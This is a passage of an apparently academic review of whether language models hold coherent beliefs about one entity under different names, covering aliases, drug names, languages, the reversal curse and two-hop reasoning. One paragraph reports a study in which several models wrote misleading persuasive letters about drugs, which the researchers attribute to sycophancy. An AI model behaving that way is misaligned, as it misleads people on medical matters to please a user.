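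A researcher can separate these explanations by asking about both facts under the name "David Guetta". If the model has a credence of 0.95 in each fact, its credence in the combination should be at least 0.9. If its credence in the combination is still 0.4, the model has trouble with combinations in general. If the model instead has a low credence that Guetta records house music, it has not applied to Guetta what it learned about Jack Back, and its credences also break the limit on the gap.

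### Paying to exchange a thing for itself

Preferences can be jointly incoherent too. Imagine an agent, human or artificial, that books musicians. It has a contract for Jack Back to play on Saturday and is certain that Jack Back is David Guetta. If it pays €100 to exchange this contract for one in which David Guetta plays the same set on the same night, it has the same booking and €100 less. If it is also willing to swap back to the original contract for free, the seller can repeat the trade and collect another €100.

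This resembles a *money pump*, the standard argument against circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each trade and end up with what they started with. That argument needs three options, but an agent that values one thing differently under two names can lose money on that thing alone.

An agent that is not certain of the identity may reasonably pay something for the exchange. If Jack Back is Guetta, the exchange gains nothing, so its value comes entirely from the possibility that he is not. Suppose the agent's identity belief is 0.95, and the best and worst musicians it might get differ in value by €1,000. If it values options by their expected worth, it should pay at most 0.05 × €1,000, or €50. With a much lower identity belief, €100 could be reasonable. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, argues more generally that the description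 of an action or outcome matters in decisions. If Tom does not know that Orwell is Blair, he might accept Orwell's judgement on a question but not Blair's.

The exception is when the description itself provides something the agent values. A promoter may know that Jack Back is David Guetta and still pay more for a contract that lets her print "David Guetta" on the posters, because more people will buy tickets. Armendt allows for this when he says that it need not be irrational to pay more for one thing than another if the two really differ in value.

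Without a check, this exception could excuse any preference. One check is to remove whatever makes the name valuable. If the performance is at a private party and nobody will hear the musician's name, the promoter's reason no longer applies. An agent that still pays for the exchange needs another reason, or its preferences are incoherent.

### How far to trust the verdict

The test is only as reliable as the measured credences. Before attributing the gap between 0.9 and 0.3 to the model, a researcher should work out how large the measurement errors would have to be to explain it. The distance to the nearest coherent credences shows that at least one of the three measurements would have to be wrong by 0.18 or more. If the model had exceeded the limit by only 0.06, an error of 0.02 in each measurement would be enough.

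Errors of that size are plausible. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, even when the events stayed the same. A small violation therefore means little until the researcher has elicited the credences carefully and estimated their noise. The context of the questions may matter too, and Filbry and colleagues ask for related probabilities both in separate chats and together in one. They also check *extensionality*, the rule that an event must get the same probability however one describes it. Applying this rule to two names assumes that *q* is 1, which is fair only if the model is certain that the names refer to the same thing.

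An error in *q* can change the test's result by itself. If a researcher took Pythia-12B's frequent "no" answers about identity at face value, *q* would be low for most pairs, and nearly any gap within a pair would pass the test. Even when *q* is accurate and low, passing shows only that the gap is compatible with coherence, not that the model has learned well.

Passing the test also doesn't make a model's beliefs true. A model that is almost certain that Guetta and Jack Back are one man, and has a credence of 0.05 under either name that he is a DJ, passes easily but is wrong about his job. A model would also pass if it were sure that Jack Back was the actor Jack Black and gave the same answers about both. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is perfectly coherent in being certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent.

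In practice, though, coherence and accuracy seem to be correlated. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked their fifteen models by each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a different law of probability and found that persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

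## Facts known under one name and missing under another

Whether a model exceeds the limit on the gap depends partly on how often its answer changes when the name does. Researchers measure this with a *substitution test*, in which they ask the same question twice and change only the description of the entity. Few have also measured the model's identity belief, so most results show that answers depend on names, not that the model is incoherent.

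### Wikipedia redirects as a source of names

Looking up "NYT" on Wikipedia leads to the article "The New York Times" through a *redirect*, a page that forwards readers from one title to another. Editors label many redirects by how the two titles are related, for example as an initialism, a birth name or a misspelling. Nishida and colleagues used these labels to build RedirectQA, the dataset that contains the names David Guetta and Jack Back.

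Not every redirect is another name for the same thing, since the title of a book may redirect to the article on its author. The researchers therefore chose 33 categories that clearly concern names, and sorted them into three groups:

- alternative names and abbreviations, such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder
- spelling variants, such as "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy
- common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo

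The dataset has 14,672 facts of 16 kinds, such as a person's occupation, taken from Wikidata and turned into questions. Each fact has a question that uses the article's main title and at least one that uses a redirect title, which makes 15,888 pairs of questions. The questions in a pair differ only in the subject's name. A model's reply counts as right if it contains any listed name for the correct answer, including an alias.

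The researchers cut the most common categories down to about 1,000 pairs each, so the overall share of pairs that a model fails is a poor guide to how often it fails on the names people use in practice. Comparisons between categories are more informative.

The tests covered 13 models. Ten were versions of Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2, whose training texts are public. The others were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B and GPT-4o-mini. None of the 13 is close to the strongest models of 2026.

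### How often a different name changes the answer

Nishida and colleagues call a pair *consistent* if the model answers both questions correctly or both incorrectly. They first tried this measure on PopQA, an older collection of factual questions, after adding redirect titles to it. Pythia-12B gave these results on 14,489 pairs:

| | Right under the main title | Wrong under the main title |
|---|---|---|
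| Right under the redirect title | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the redirect title | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Pythia-12B was right under only one of the two names in 23.7 percent of pairs. This figure understates the effect of the name, because the model got nearly half the pairs wrong under both names, and those pairs count as consistent. When it answered correctly under the main title, it failed under the redirect title 40 percent of the time.

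When the name changed, the model lost 2,821 correct answers and gained 608. Random variation alone would have produced about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain most of the losses.

On RedirectQA, every model gave inconsistent answers to some pairs. Alternative names and abbreviations caused the most inconsistency, spelling variants caused the least, and common errors generally fell in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often contain the usual name or other clues to what it refers to. Larger models tended to be more consistent within several model families, with some exceptions.

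Some of the trouble with initialisms may come from ambiguity. The same letters can stand for many organisations, and the researchers' filter for ambiguous names would not catch every case.

When Pythia-12B doesn't recognise a name, it may guess that the person is an actor. Asked for the occupation of Stan Covaleski, a misspelling of the baseball player Stan Coveleski's name, it answered "actor", just as it had for Jack Back. A default guess would explain the answer about Jack Back without supposing that the model confused him with Jack Black. It would also mean that some correct answers are lucky, because the guess is right whenever the unfamiliar name belongs to an actor.

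The researchers checked identity beliefs in only one of the 13 models, Pythia-12B, and its answers were barely better than guesses. Those answers also don't explain why some names produced less consistent answers than others. The model affirmed 39 percent of the true pairs involving alternative names or abbreviations but only 31 percent of those involving spelling variants, even though spelling variants produced more consistent answers. The wording of the identity questions may be partly responsible, since a model could recognise that two names belong to one newspaper but misjudge whether one is an initialism for the other. Either way, RedirectQA provides good evidence that models' answers depend on the name used, but almost no evidence of joint incoherence.

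### The effect of name frequency

Language models tend to know more about entities that their training texts mention often. Nishida and colleagues tested whether mentions under one name also help models answer questions that use another. For models whose training texts are public, they used software that links names to Wikipedia articles. They counted how often the texts mentioned each entity under any name, and how often under the exact name in the question.

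If a model stored facts separately for each name, its ability to answer a question about a person should depend only on how often its training data mentioned them by the name in the question. Thousands of sentences about "Stevie Wonder" would not help it answer a question that used his birth name, Stevland Hardaway Judkins. If the model pooled everything it learned about a person, only the total number of mentions across all names should matter.

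The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated *partial correlations*, which measure how closely one count is related to accuracy after removing the part the other count explains. The table gives the results on questions that used redirect titles for the smallest and largest models in two families.

| Model | Mentions under any name | Mentions under the name in the question |
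|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.07 | 0.11 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant. The researchers conclude that a model's memory for facts depends on names but is not tied to a single one. For questions that used the main title, the total number of mentions still mattered, but the frequency of the title added little or nothing.

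This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. A partial correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2 percent of the remaining variation in accuracy. The trend with model size is also inconsistent. The total count became more important from the smallest to the largest Pythia model, but in OLMo 2 it became less important, and the frequency of the particular name became slightly more important.

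The apparent sharing between names could also have simpler causes. If the software miscounts a name, the total may predict accuracy only because it helps to correct the miscount. The redirect titles also include spelling variants, which share most of their letters with the main title, so a model could apply what it learned about "Sarkozy" to "Sarközy" without being able to connect two names as different as Guetta's.

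The analysis also leaves out the rarest names, because it covers only those that the software found at least once in the training texts. For Pythia, that was 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name. The connection between names may be weaker among the rest. Some experiments on editing models test the connection more directly by teaching a model a fact under one name and asking for it under another.

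### Brand and generic names of drugs

Patients often call a drug by its brand name, such as Tylenol, instead of its generic name, acetaminophen. A model that has learned fewer facts about the drug under its brand name could give them worse advice.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested this by swapping brand and generic drug names in two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Physicians reviewed the changed questions and removed any that the new name made wrong or ambiguous. The resulting test, called RABBITS, has 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Nearly all the original questions used generic names, so the results concern a change from generic to brand names.

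The change lowered accuracy by 1 to 10 percent, and by 4 percent on average. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 76.6 to 69.7 percent. Models available only through a company's interface were more accurate and lost less accuracy.

Gallifant and colleagues also tested whether the models could match the brand and generic names of the drugs in the test. The larger models chose the right match in more than 97 percent of multiple-choice questions, so they seem to have believed in most cases that the two names refer to the same drug. RABBITS therefore comes closer than RedirectQA to showing joint incoherence.

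The 97 percent score does not rule out ignorance of the names as a large part of the loss. It is the share of questions answered correctly, not a model's credence that two particular names refer to one drug. Recognising the right name in a list is also easier than thinking of it while answering a question about a patient. The researchers replaced about two names per question on average, so if a model failed to recognise 3 percent of them, up to 6 percent of the questions could contain an unfamiliar name. Ignorance would probably still explain only part of the loss, since an unfamiliar name need not lead to a wrong answer.

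Generic names can also contain useful information. Drugs whose names end in "-olol" are usually beta blockers, but the brand name "Tenormin" has no such clue. So a model could be less accurate when a brand name replaces the generic one, even if it has connected the two names.

Gallifant and colleagues suspected another cause, that the models had seen the examination questions in training. A model that remembers a question and its answer may do well until someone changes the wording. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for passages that overlapped with the questions, and found a contamination rate of 99 percent for MedQA's test questions and 34 percent for MedMCQA's.

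But accuracy fell more on MedMCQA than on MedQA, even though MedQA had far more overlap. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation, in which changing a name disrupts the memory of a question. The researchers think the difference in contamination explains the result, and it might if a model has memorised a MedQA question so well that it still recognises it with a new drug name. In that case, its score under the brand name would also reflect memory of the test and be a poor measure of its knowledge of the drug.

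A version of OLMo trained only on Dolma lost nothing on MedQA and about 3 percentage points on MedMCQA. This is weak support for contamination as the cause, because 3 points is only about ten questions, and the model's MedQA score was 31 percent, so it had little room to fall. Contamination remains plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from a real difference in what the models knew under each name.

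### Asking for advice that treats one drug as two

Some of the same researchers later tested what models do when a request depends on the mistake. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. Since the names refer to the same drug, the advice makes no sense. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied for all 50 drugs in the test, and Llama-3-8B complied for 47. Llama-3-70B refused most often, but for only 21 drugs.

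Chen and colleagues based their claim that the models knew the names matched on the earlier RABBITS results. They attribute the letters to *sycophancy*, a tendency to go along with a user even when the user is wrong. This seems more likely than a failure to connect the names, because GPT-4 refused 32 of the 50 requests when the prompt allowed it to refuse but added no information about the drugs.

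Adding a reminder about the names raised the number of refusals to 47 for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in each of these cases the model explained that the two names referred to the same drug. It is hard to know how much of this came from the models' own knowledge, because the study describes the reminder in two different ways. In the methods section, it is an instruction to recall how the names correspond, but in the discussion, it tells the models that the names refer to the same drug.

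The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of good responses. The model went from refusing 12 of 100 similar requests about cancer drugs to refusing all 100, and it gave the right reason 79 times. None of these cancer drugs had appeared in the fine-tuning, so the model may have learned to use identities it already knew. But it could also have learned to say that any two drug names in such a request mean the same thing. It complied with 15 of 20 reasonable requests in a small check. A better control would use many pairs of different drugs.

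A letter that a model writes on request is poor evidence of a split representation. The model may write text that conflicts with its other answers because someone asked for it, just as people can write an advertisement for something they don't believe in.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and there appears to be no published test that swaps drug names in questions to models from 2025 or 2026. The question still matters because people encounter different names. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted drug names in language models' recommendations about mental health. Among the replies that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, 35 percent of those to patients included the brand name Zoloft, compared with about 17 percent of those to clinicians. If a model was less accurate about the drug under its brand name, patients would be more likely than clinicians to be harmed, because they would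 be more likely to ask about "Zoloft". The count does not show whether any model has this weakness.

### Languages as a second kind of alias

Many entities have different names in different languages, and training texts in one language may contain facts missing from texts in another. A model can therefore know a fact about London under only one of the names "Londres" and "London", as can also happen with two names in English.

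*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) uses the term *multisense consistency*, after Frege's notion of sense, for agreement across different ways of expressing the same meaning. The paper tests a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. GPT-3.5 translated the questions itself, so it should treat each question and its translation as having the same meaning.

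This indirectly checks identity belief, but for whole questions rather than names. In the tests of simple facts, the model translated only the text around the name, so "Friedrich Schiller" stayed the same in every language. Native speakers judged these translations largely correct, so mistranslation probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

The researchers also measured random variation by asking the same English questions twice. On questions about Olympic medallists in downhill skiing, GPT-3.5's two answers matched 88.9 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 61.5 percent when it answered its own English rewording of the questions. For example, it correctly named Brigitte Oertli as a medallist in 1988, but answered "Karin Dedler" when the wording changed. So some of the disagreement between languages may come from rewording alone.

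Except in arithmetic, GPT-3.5 was about equally accurate in all five languages, but its answers agreed across languages much less often than they could have at those accuracies. It must have got different questions right in different languages, which its accuracy scores barely showed.

Ohmer and colleagues found more direct evidence that the language of the question mattered. They asked GPT-3.5 when writers were born and where companies had their headquarters, with equal numbers of writers and companies associated with each of the five languages. The model usually did relatively better when the question was in the language associated with the writer or company. Its accuracy on Dutch writers, for example, was almost 4 percentage points higher in Dutch than its average across all five languages. Dutch texts probably mention Dutch writers more often than texts in other languages do, so this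 looks similar to the frequency effect in RedirectQA, though the researchers did not count mentions.

A model's answers can also differ between languages because it misunderstands the task. In one test, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Its answers agreed with the English ones 58 percent of the time when researchers translated only the instructions into German, and 89 percent when they translated only the sentences. Most of the disagreement came from the instructions, so low agreement on this test is not a sign of missing facts.

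Even a careful translation of a question may express a different concept from the original. Schools in many English-speaking countries teach that there are seven continents, while many in Spanish-speaking countries count the Americas as one and teach six. A model that answers "seven" in English and "*seis*" in Spanish may have understood each question as a local speaker would. The answers conflict only if "continent" and "*continente*" express the same concept. Questions about dates of birth and the locations of headquarters are safer because their answers depend less on local conventions.

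The experiment in which Liu and colleagues added English names in brackets avoids several of these difficulties. Because the rest of the question stayed in the original language, better understanding of the instructions cannot explain the improvement in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. This is clearer evidence than the GPT-3.5 results that the name itself matters.

Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models the same 100 questions in English and Turkish to test whether they were equally accurate in both. As the GPT-3.5 results show, a model can be equally accurate in two languages and still answer different questions correctly in each, so researchers have to compare its answers question by question to detect the difference.

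## The same entity as subject and as answer

A model can also fail to connect what it knows about an entity when the name stays the same. Suppose it learns from the sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone". It may then name Tom Smith's wife correctly but be unable to name Mary Stone's husband. Mary Stone was the answer to be predicted in the training sentence, but she is the subject when the model is asked who her husband is.

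### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave this failure its name. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. These are the shares of questions that the largest version answered correctly:

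| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was given a description that had followed a name in training, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. The training set also included 30 celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, but these examples did not teach the model to reverse the others. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models can reverse a sentence when it is in the prompt, so the failure is in using facts stored in their parameters.

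Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79 percent of the time. They then asked for the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs, and it was right for only 33 percent, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son.

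This comparison is less well controlled than the one with invented celebrities. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training texts stated each fact in each order. The researchers also kept only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, which favours questions asking for the parent. Some parents may also share their names with other people.

The gap is much smaller in newer models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts. A direct question asked for the entity that came later in the Wikipedia passage, and a reverse question asked for the one that came earlier. They compared accuracy on the two kinds of question for facts that a model could complete when it saw the original passage up to the answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly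 answered 82.9 percent of the direct questions and 74 percent of the reverse ones. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions without reasoning.

These results do not show that newer models have learned to reverse facts, because large training sets contain many facts in both orders, and a model that has seen both orders does not need to reverse them. A fair comparison with the 2023 experiment would require new facts that the model learns in only one order.

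### Two roles in two parts of the network

Wang and Sun's explanation begins with where a model represents an entity. When the model reads "Mary Stone" in a question, its lower layers form a representation of her at the end of the name. When it predicts "Mary Stone" after "Tom Smith's wife is", her name is not yet in the text, so the upper layers have to build a state from which the model can write "Mary" and then "Stone".

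Training rewards the upper-layer state for producing the right words, but does not require it to match the state the lower layers form when they read those words. The sentence about Tom can therefore teach the model to get from his name to Mary Stone's without changing what it retrieves when it reads hers. Wang and Sun call this *inconsistency*. If they are right, the model has two unconnected representations of Mary Stone, one as subject and one as answer.

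To test this, they first replaced the names of entities and relations in an artificial world with adjustable vectors, one for each, and trained small transformers to pick out the entity that completes each fact. The world had six pairs of inverse relations, like "wife" and "husband". For five-eighths of the entities, the models saw every fact in both directions and could learn which relations were inverses. For the rest, they saw only one direction, chosen at random, and were tested on the other.

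The models learned to reverse. The researchers measured success by *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of per-question scores that are 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Across models with 1 to 18 layers and training sets with 2,500 to 100,000 fully reversible entities, this average ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because each is the best that any saved version of a model reached on the test questions.

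Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained models to predict the names. With 50,000 fully reversible entities, accuracy on the reversed questions was 0.0 percent, whatever the number of layers. Models trained on the same number of entities without names had scored at least 0.94, which means they ranked the right answer first for at least 88 percent of the questions. Transformers can therefore learn inverse relations, but adding names changes several things at once, and this comparison does not show which of them causes the failure.

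### Interference between similar names

One of those changes is overlapping names. In the experiment, ten entities shared each first name and ten shared each surname. Wang and Sun call the resulting interference *entanglement*, and derive it from how training changes an MLP layer.

Let *x* and *y* be the representations of two people that the layer produces from their names. Let α and β be lists that show how active each of the layer's neurons is for each name, and let *u* and *v* be the changes in *x* and *y* that would most quickly reduce the model's errors. One training step with step size η changes the representations by:

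- Δ*x* = η(α·α)*u* + η(α·β)*v*
- Δ*y* = η(β·β)*v* + η(α·β)*u*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so α·β measures how much the two names activate the same neurons. If it is zero, each representation changes only in response to its own errors; otherwise, each also changes in response to the other's.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and one entry in its output makes the word "pilot" more likely. The model trains on "Mary Stone is a pilot" with a step size of 0.1. The model also represents another person, Mary Wells, whom the sentence does not mention. The numbers are invented.

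| Neuron | Activity for Mary Stone | Activity for Mary Wells | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to "Mary" | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Responds to "Stone" | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Responds to "Wells" | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The "pilot" entry for each person is the sum of the weights of her active neurons. For Mary Stone it rises from 0.5 to 0.7, as it should. For Mary Wells it rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the model is now more likely to call her a pilot too. The equation gives the same result. With α·α = 2, α·β = 1, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, Mary Wells's entry moves half as far as Mary Stone's.

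If the same step also includes a sentence that should lower the entry for Mary Wells by an equal amount, the two changes cancel at the shared neuron. Mary Stone's entry then rises by only 0.1 and Mary Wells's falls by the same amount, half as much as each would move without the overlap. More training can separate the two women, but the interference slows this. The equation is also a simplification because it holds the neurons' activity fixed, while in a real model the earlier layers change too.

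The same equation may explain why aliases are difficult. When two names refer to one person, the overlap term would usefully carry a fact learned under one name over to the other. But at first the overlap depends mostly on spelling, so it would probably help less with a pseudonym such as "Jack Back" than with a spelling variant, unless earlier layers have already learned to connect the two names.

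### Redesigned models as a test

If inconsistency causes the reversal curse, representing an entity the same way as subject and as answer should remove it. Wang and Sun did this with a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. The lower layers turn each name into a vector, and the upper layers predict the answer's vector instead of its words. Training rewards predictions that are closer to the lower layers' vector for the right entity than to their vectors for other entities in the same batch. Mary Stone then has the same vector in both roles.

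The redesigned models learned to reverse facts about entities with names. The best model, with one layer for reading names and one for predicting, scored 0.86, while a model with three reading layers and 18 predicting layers scored 0.23. Wang and Sun had expected entanglement to get worse with depth, because distortions build up from layer to layer. More overlap between names also lowered the scores, and some deeper models scored almost zero when 20 entities shared each part of a name.

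They then reduced the entanglement. Making the layers wider helped a little, but replacing the part that reads names with a *memory layer* helped much more. A memory layer is a very wide layer in which each name activates only a few units, so each name effectively has its own adjustable vector. That part of the network had 61.1 million effective parameters in the wider model and 61.4 million in the memory-layer model, so extra capacity does not explain the difference. However, a memory layer made no difference in a standard model that predicts words. On this evidence, inconsistency blocks reversal completely, and entanglement limits how well a model does once inconsistency is gone.

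Reversal also helped the redesigned models combine facts. If a model stores "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", it can calculate that X plus Y is 8, but it must then assign that value to Z, which appeared only as an answer. A model with both changes scored 0.72 on new problems of this kind, while standard models failed.

These experiments support the diagnosis for small models in artificial worlds. They are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, because JEPA changes the whole training objective as well as tying the roles together, and the researchers had to decide in advance which layer should hold the entities. The memory layer also relies on every name belonging to a different entity, and Wang and Sun acknowledge that it would hinder learning where synonyms exist. Giving each name its own vector would keep Mary Stone and Mary Wells apart, but it would also separate David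 Guetta from his alias, Jack Back.

### Rival explanations

Berglund and colleagues suggested a simpler cause. When a model learns to predict Mary Stone from Tom Smith, the training step may add information about her to the model's representation of him. Because the step doesn't involve predicting him from her, it doesn't add information about him to the representation of her. On this account, the model stores the fact in only one direction, even if it represents each person well.

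Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, extending earlier work that attributed the reversal curse to asymmetric weights. In their model, each person has the same fixed vector as subject and as answer, so the representation is consistent. The learned weights work like a table that gives each answer a score for each subject. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises Bob's score when the subject is Alice. But when the subject is Bob and the question asks for his wife, every possible wife gets the same score.

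The proof covers training in which every fact appears in one direction only. Wang and Sun's models without names also had a single vector for each entity, but they were trained on both directions for most entities and learned to reverse facts about the rest. The two results are compatible. A model may need both examples that teach it which relations are inverses and a shared representation of each entity before it can apply what it has learned.

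Ma and colleagues also proved that their one-layer model can reverse facts if its training includes statements that each entity is itself. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with 100 invented couples. When trained only on who each wife's husband was, the model gave almost no correct answers about who each husband's wife was. Accuracy rose to about 50 percent when the training also included sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The plainer "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Accuracy also depended on name length, and was near 100 percent for one-token names and 10 percent for three-token names.

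The successful version turns reversal into a problem about two descriptions of the same man, "Alice's husband" and "Bob". The model learns that Alice's husband has a wife named Alice, learns separately that his name is Bob, and then has to say who Bob's wife is. It succeeded half the time, which is some evidence that a small model can carry a fact from one description to another. But the result depended on weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights. Lowering it cut accuracy to 12 percent.

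A different explanation is that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it from one side. Calderon and colleagues defend this view with multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was one of four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

That conclusion seems too strong. Their example is the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can recall the club when it reads the name and match it to the question, using only the link from band to club. Reasoning before answering could help in the same way, because the model can write down a likely band and then check it. A recall problem also fits the GPT-3 experiment poorly, since a link that was stored but hard to retrieve should have made the right name slightly more probable than a random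 one.

### A split entity or a missing inference

A model that fails to reverse a sentence has not always made a mistake. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, "Mary Stone is a pilot" gives no reason to answer "Mary Stone" when someone asks for the name of a pilot. A failed reversal can suggest that the model represents one entity as two only when the original fact settles the answer to the reversed question.

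Even then, the model might not know that if A is B's wife, B is A's husband. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training small models from scratch on invented families. After a model had read "A is the father of B", they could ask "Who is the son of A?", which requires the inverse relation but keeps the order of the names, or "Who is the father of B?", which keeps the relation but reverses the order. With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95 percent of questions about inverse relations in the original order, but they did far worse when the order was reversed. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which appeared in both orders in training.

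These results come mostly from single runs on artificial text, but they are evidence against the idea that the main cause is a missing rule about relations. They do not help us choose between Wang and Sun's account and the idea that the fact is stored in only one direction, because both predict trouble when an entity moves from answer to subject.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internals of models that had overcome the reversal curse. They hid words in the training sentences and trained the models to restore them, so the models sometimes had to predict the name mentioned first from the rest of the sentence. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT-Large answered 86 percent of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 3 4B answered 45 percent. Both scored zero when the training never hid the name mentioned first.

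Although the models could now reverse facts, their hidden states for a fact and its reverse were still far apart, and a probe could not find a consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored each fact twice. The evidence for this is limited, because they compared the states just before the model answered. A model about to write "Tom Smith" should be in a different state from one about to write "Mary Stone", even if both answers come from one stored fact. They reply that a fact and its reverse should at least be closer than unrelated facts, but their probes could have missed a nonlinear connection.

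The reversal curse is therefore not clearly a case of a model representing one entity as two. The experiments show that a model can store a fact about two people in a way that lets it recall only one of them from the other. Wang and Sun's redesigned models make it plausible that separate representations of an entity as subject and as answer contribute to this, but Ma and colleagues' proof shows that it can happen without them. Behaviour alone may not show whether a model has separate representations, since the model has to reverse any fact it learned with Mary Stone as the answer before it can use that fact with her as the subject.

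The failure is not incoherent by itself either. When a model answers "I don't know" to "Who is Mary Stone's husband?", it has no belief that conflicts with "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone". It resembles Lucille, who recognised a name that she could not recall. The model's beliefs conflict only if it also believes something that rules out this marriage, such as that Mary Stone is married to someone else and has only one husband.

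The curse does affect how researchers should measure an identity belief. "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" refer to the same person, but GPT-3 could sometimes produce the description when given the name and never the name when given the description. Someone who asked only "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" would conclude that the model had not linked the two. A yes-or-no question that contains both the name and the description avoids this problem, because the model can use the link in whichever direction it has stored it. But a confident "yes" does not mean that the model can produce the name when the prompt contains only the description.

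## New facts that a model can state but not use

The reversal curse limits which questions will bring out a stored fact. A model can also state a new fact correctly whenever it is asked, yet fail to use it in the next step of an answer. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on sentences saying that a Frenchwoman has become a citizen of Japan. When a user asks for her citizenship, the model answers "Japan". When the user asks for the head of state of her country of citizenship, the model names the president of France. Balesni, Korbak and Evans named this failure in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024).

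Japan is the *bridge entity* in the second question, the unnamed thing that joins the two facts. When the model answers the first question correctly, it affirms that "Japan" and "the country of which she is a citizen" refer to the same country. The new fact is therefore an identity belief, and a researcher who checks that the model has learned it has also measured that belief. This makes the two-hop curse closer to joint incoherence than most of the failures in RedirectQA or the reversal experiments.

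### How often the second step fails

In the preprint *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three open models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The questions came from MQuAKE, a public collection of invented changes to real facts. Shi fine-tuned a model on one change at a time, using one sentence that stated the change and six paraphrases of it. The main test had 213 two-hop questions, in which the first step needed the changed fact and the second an unchanged one. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

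When asked directly, the fine-tuned models gave the new fact 97 to 100 percent of the time. Before fine-tuning, they could state 86 to 91 percent of the second facts. Yet each model answered only 30 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. Facts missing before fine-tuning cannot explain most of the wrong answers, because a model that lacked the first fact in at most 3 percent of cases and the second in at most 14 percent had both in at least 83 percent.

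Models of this size also have trouble using facts from their original training. The unedited models answered 51 to 54 percent of such questions correctly when the questions were based on the original facts instead of the changed ones. Fine-tuned facts were even harder for the models to use.

Some of the wrong answers conflict with the new fact. After learning that gelato came from Portugal, Qwen2.5-7B completed "The capital of the country where gelato originated is" with "Rome". Other answers are harder to interpret. After learning that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya was a citizen of Latvia, the same model gave her country's official language as "Latvia". Between 25 and 56 percent of the errors repeated the bridge entity (here, Latvia). The model had trained on the same seven sentences 40 times and may have learned to produce the word too readily, so its answer probably doesn't reflect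 a belief that Latvia is a language.

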